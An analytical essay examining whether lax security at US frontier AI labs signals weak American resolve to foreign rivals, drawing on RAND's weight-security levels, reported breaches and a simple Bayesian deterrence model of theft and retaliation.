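For poor security at AI labs to damage America's reputation for resolve, foreign governments would have to notice it and attribute it to a lack of will. They have almost certainly noticed it. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Within two days, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) had reported the news to readers in India and Israel. Both introduced it as a story about inadequate protection. It is much harder to establish whether any government attributed the poor security to a lack of will.

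### How well the labs protect their models

The reviews used a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI. RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff or breaking in with weapons, and estimated which attackers could manage each. It then defined each of five security levels by the most capable attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

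| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Tightly controlled access to weights, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
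| 5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, eight independent layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about the lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep every attacker out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power.

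The labs have made some progress. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards level 5, estimated in the talk *Security* that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. By mid-2026 the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly level 3 and noted that Anthropic had adopted at least one level 4 measure, which lets only approved programs run. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reported that two people familiar with the matter placed both labs at or just below level 3 in December.

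Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had written in August that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using new chains of software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard. Not all the labs plan to reach the highest security levels, either. According to AI Lab Watch's post on the companies' security plans, Google DeepMind's framework recommends level 4 at most, for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement.

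Some failures have been more basic. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of a programming tool and information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model itself. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, adds that a security start-up broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts.

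### What the warnings claim

Most people who warn about lab security say the labs are easy to steal from. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, that the labs were handing their most important secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He thought a spy could learn many of them by going to a San Francisco party. He expected Chinese espionage to grow enormously once China's leaders understood how much advanced AI would matter. He attributes this to the secrets being valuable and easy to reach, and does not suggest that lax security has made China's leaders doubt American resolve.

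The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, likewise treats unreleased models as attractive targets for theft and sabotage. Harjas thinks the labs should not build more advanced models until they can keep state hackers out, because a model that could do the work of AI researchers would be extremely useful to whoever stole it.

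Heiding and Inglis (2026) come closer to an argument about reputation in *America's Endangered AI*. They say that Silicon Valley left its systems vulnerable because it "prioritized speed over security". But they blame foreign governments' growing boldness on "limited response and failed cyber deterrence", which are failures by Washington. In their account, poor security makes theft possible, and the government's weak response encourages more of it.

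Heiding and Inglis's evidence does not separate the effect of poor security from that of weak retaliation. They cite a catalogue of more than 300 serious cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024, and write that the United States failed to secure its assets in every one. If every victim was poorly protected and the government's retaliation was always weak, the cases can't show which of these mattered to the thieves. Heiding and Inglis would need cases in which only one was present, such as well-protected companies whose government never retaliated.

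Inferring a lack of will from poor lab security takes several more steps. American leaders say AI is vital to national power and know the labs are vulnerable, yet they have left most of the problem to the companies. A foreign observer could conclude that they don't believe their own statements about AI, that they can't make rich and popular companies comply, or that they won't accept the expense and disruption of better security. The first is a judgment about American interests, and the second is about the government's power over its own companies. Only the third is about will, and even that might apply more to confronting American business than to confronting China.

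Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, made a criticism that fits the first of these. Faisal reports that she saw a mismatch between what the labs say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. An observer who agreed with her might conclude that the labs were exaggerating the dangers and that their models were less worth stealing.

### Whether anyone abroad has drawn the inference

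None of these writers quotes a foreign official or strategist who treats lab security as a sign of American will, and no such statement appears to be publicly known. That is only weak evidence that nobody thinks this way. An intelligence service with this view would have no reason to publish it, and a remark in a Chinese or Russian military journal could easily go unnoticed abroad.

The nearest thing to evidence of how rivals would read poor lab security is a guess by an American, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he says that Chinese military hackers are likely "laughing hilariously" at Americans fighting among themselves. His remark was about infighting, not lab security, and he wasn't reporting anything the hackers had said.

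Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also reports that China threatened countermeasures against American restrictions. China would have had little need to make that threat if it had been certain Washington would do nothing, so the threat is weak evidence that Beijing thought sanctions were possible despite years of lax security at American labs.

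### Why a rival might blame the company

The British government decided to withdraw HMS *Endurance*, but companies make most decisions about lab security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe some voluntary commitments in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, and doubt that self-regulation is adequate given competitive pressure and the companies' inconsistent approaches. If a lab gives too many engineers access to its model weights, an American president may not know.

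Competition is enough to explain much of the laxity. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, writes that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company could not accept a security measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a rival. Companies therefore tighten security gradually, and Brundage did not expect this to be enough to keep out sophisticated state hackers. Less drastic measures have drawbacks too. Restricting access to weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and dividing up information means fewer people can spot a mistake.

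Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A security measure that slows one lab by 10 percent may be bad for that lab, even though the country would be better off if every lab adopted it. A private company that declines to go first is following its commercial interests, and its decision doesn't show whether the American government would defend an ally.

Some standard government security measures also suit the industry poorly. Thiergart argues that security clearances take too long, and that the labs can't replace the many foreign citizens on their technical staff. Strict separation of information would reduce productivity too much. A foreign intelligence service that understands the industry therefore has reason to expect lax security under almost any American government.

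Mercer's theory supports the same conclusion. Chinese intelligence welcomes lax American security, so Chinese officials would tend to attribute it to the pressures on the companies. Mercer would expect an ally worried about the same laxity to be more inclined to see a flaw in American character.

Rivals also spy on each other and expect to be spied on. RAND cites a report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. And successful espionage doesn't show that the victim didn't care. Brundage notes that Iran went to great lengths to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Israel and the United States still sabotaged it, but few people would conclude that Iran lacked resolve.

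The American government has trouble protecting even its own secrets. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours during a test. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). If systems that the government runs and values highly have such flaws, flaws at a private lab are poor evidence that the government doesn't care about the lab.

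But the division between company and state is becoming less clear. That same month the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for all customers. Ten days earlier, President Trump had set up a system for federal agencies to vet advanced models before release, but made it voluntary for developers. If the administration can take a lab's best products off the market, it could presumably also order the lab to improve its security. The more often it intervenes, the more deliberate its silence about security will look.

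### How much of the temptation comes from the open door

A version of the earlier numerical example can show how little the signal might matter. Suppose again that observers think the American government is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute. A resolute government retaliates for 90 percent of the thefts it knows about and an irresolute one for 20 percent, so the expected chance of retaliation is 0.55. Because companies make most of the decisions about security, suppose that labs are lax under 80 percent of resolute governments and 90 percent of irresolute ones. An observer who sees lax labs then puts the chance that the government is resolute at

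0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.47,

and the chance of retaliation at

0.47 × 0.9 + 0.53 × 0.2 ≈ 0.53.

Let a successful theft be worth 10 to the thief. Retaliation costs the thief 4 whether or not the theft succeeds, and the attempt takes effort worth 1. If *s* is the chance of success and *r* the chance of retaliation, the thief's average gain is

10*s* − 4*r* − 1.

At a well-guarded lab, where *s* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.55, the thief would lose 2.2 on average and so stays away. If lax security raises *s* to 0.6 and lowers *r* to 0.53, the thief would gain about 2.9 on average. Easier theft accounts for 5 of the roughly 5.1 improvement in the thief's average payoff, and the lower opinion of American resolve accounts for less than 0.1.

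For well-guarded and poorly guarded labs in the same country, the table shows how the thief's gain changes with what the thief has learned about the government.

| What the thief has seen | Chance of retaliation | Gain at a well-guarded lab | Gain at a poorly guarded lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.55 | −2.2 | +2.8 |
| Lax labs, with security left to companies | 0.53 | −2.1 | +2.9 |
| Lax labs, after the government has taken charge | 0.33 | −1.3 | +3.7 |
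| A known theft that went unanswered | 0.28 | −1.1 | +3.9 |

In every row of the table, the thief attacks the poorly guarded lab but not the well-guarded one. A bad reputation adds at most about 1.1 to the thief's gain, while poor protection adds 5.

Lax security would do just as little to embolden a challenger elsewhere. The ordinary challenger in the earlier example acted only when it put the chance of firmness below one third. After seeing lax labs, it would still put that chance at 0.53, even if it considered theft from a company fully comparable to an attack on an ally.

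Nobody has measured how often resolute and irresolute governments leave labs poorly secured, so the 80 and 90 percent figures are illustrative. But the result depends on their ratio, not on how common lax security is. If the figures were 40 and 45 percent, the expected chance of retaliation would still be 0.53. Lax security would tempt the ordinary challenger only if it were more than four times as common under irresolute governments as under resolute ones.

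### A theft that goes unanswered

Once the government knows about a theft and who did it, doing nothing is a choice, which makes it much more like backing down. If inaction is as informative as the retreat in the earlier example, the expected chance of retaliation falls to 0.28. This raises the thief's gain by about thirteen times as much as the signal from lax security did. It could also tempt the ordinary challenger in another dispute, if nearly all of the lesson carried over.

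For silence to look irresolute, the thief has to believe that the government knew about the theft. Suppose there is an even chance that Washington never discovered it. A resolute government would then stay silent 55 percent of the time and an irresolute one 90 percent of the time. Silence would lower the thief's estimate of how likely Washington is to punish a theft it knows about only to 0.47. Such uncertainty may be common, since national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

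A public accusation removes most of that doubt. After the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their advisory on distillation, the United States could no longer seem unaware of it, so the lack of penalties since then resembles an unanswered theft more than lax security does. The match is still imperfect because the legal status of distillation is disputed, Beijing may not have ordered the campaigns, and the United States may still respond.

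### If the government took charge

Lax lab security would reveal more about the government's resolve if the government were responsible for that security. Mitch and colleagues describe four possible arrangements. In the strictest, Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, and a federal body would inspect them, try to break into their systems and penalise those that fell short. The second would make good security a condition of selling to the federal government, the third would have the industry certify itself, and the fourth would rely on voluntary cooperation. Mitch and colleagues think the first has the best chance of stopping state hackers but would also burden the industry most.

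Suppose that under the strictest arrangement, only 20 percent of resolute governments left lab security lax, while 90 percent of irresolute ones still did. A challenger who saw lax security would now put the chance that the government is resolute at only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.18, and the expected chance of retaliation would fall to about 0.33. That is just low enough to tempt the ordinary challenger in another dispute. Good security would now raise the expected chance of retaliation to 0.82, slightly more than the 0.77 that followed a firm response to a challenge in the earlier example.

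Even a determined government might not be able to achieve this, so 20 percent may be too low. The answer probably depends on what it is trying to protect. Brundage is fairly optimistic about protecting model weights, because they are so large that a data centre can limit how fast they leave, and few employees need to handle them directly. The ideas behind the models are harder to keep secret. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found 44 ways they can leak, including casual conversations and conference talks. So a researcher's careless remark would reveal little about a government's will, though the theft of a complete set of weights from a lab under federal protection might reveal much more.

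### Better locks or clearer threats

If lax security only gives thieves an opportunity, the remedy is to tighten it. In the example, with a 53 percent chance of retaliation, the thief gives up once its chance of success falls below about 31 percent. A government with a worse reputation needs tighter security, because if the chance of retaliation is 28 percent, the thief's chance of success has to fall below 21 percent.

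In the example, threats alone do not deter theft from a poorly guarded lab, because the thief still gains 1 on average even if retaliation is certain. With the chance of retaliation at 0.53, the United States would have to raise the penalty from 4 to about 9.4 to deter the theft.

Both remedies become harder as models become more valuable. If the stolen model could automate AI research, as Aschenbrenner and Harjas fear, it might be worth 100 to the thief instead of 10. The chance of success would then have to fall to about 3 percent, unless the penalty rose.

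If lax security or unanswered theft also damages America's reputation, then what the government says and does after a theft matters too. Heiding and Inglis recommend binding minimum security standards for frontier labs and want the US government to declare that large-scale theft of AI technology is a strategic attack. They propose responding to such a theft with sanctions, tighter export controls, prosecutions and, if necessary, cyberattacks on the thief's infrastructure.

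The case for minimum standards does not depend on who is right about reputation, because better security makes theft harder either way. A declaration is riskier, because it would turn a theft that the United States might have quietly tolerated into a public test of its word. Suppose a declaration led resolute governments to retaliate for 99 percent of known thefts instead of 90 percent, while irresolute ones still retaliated for only 20 percent. If both kinds of government were thought equally likely, the expected chance of retaliation would rise from 55 percent to about 60 percent. But if a known theft then went unanswered, it would fall to 21 percent, compared with 28 percent without the declaration.
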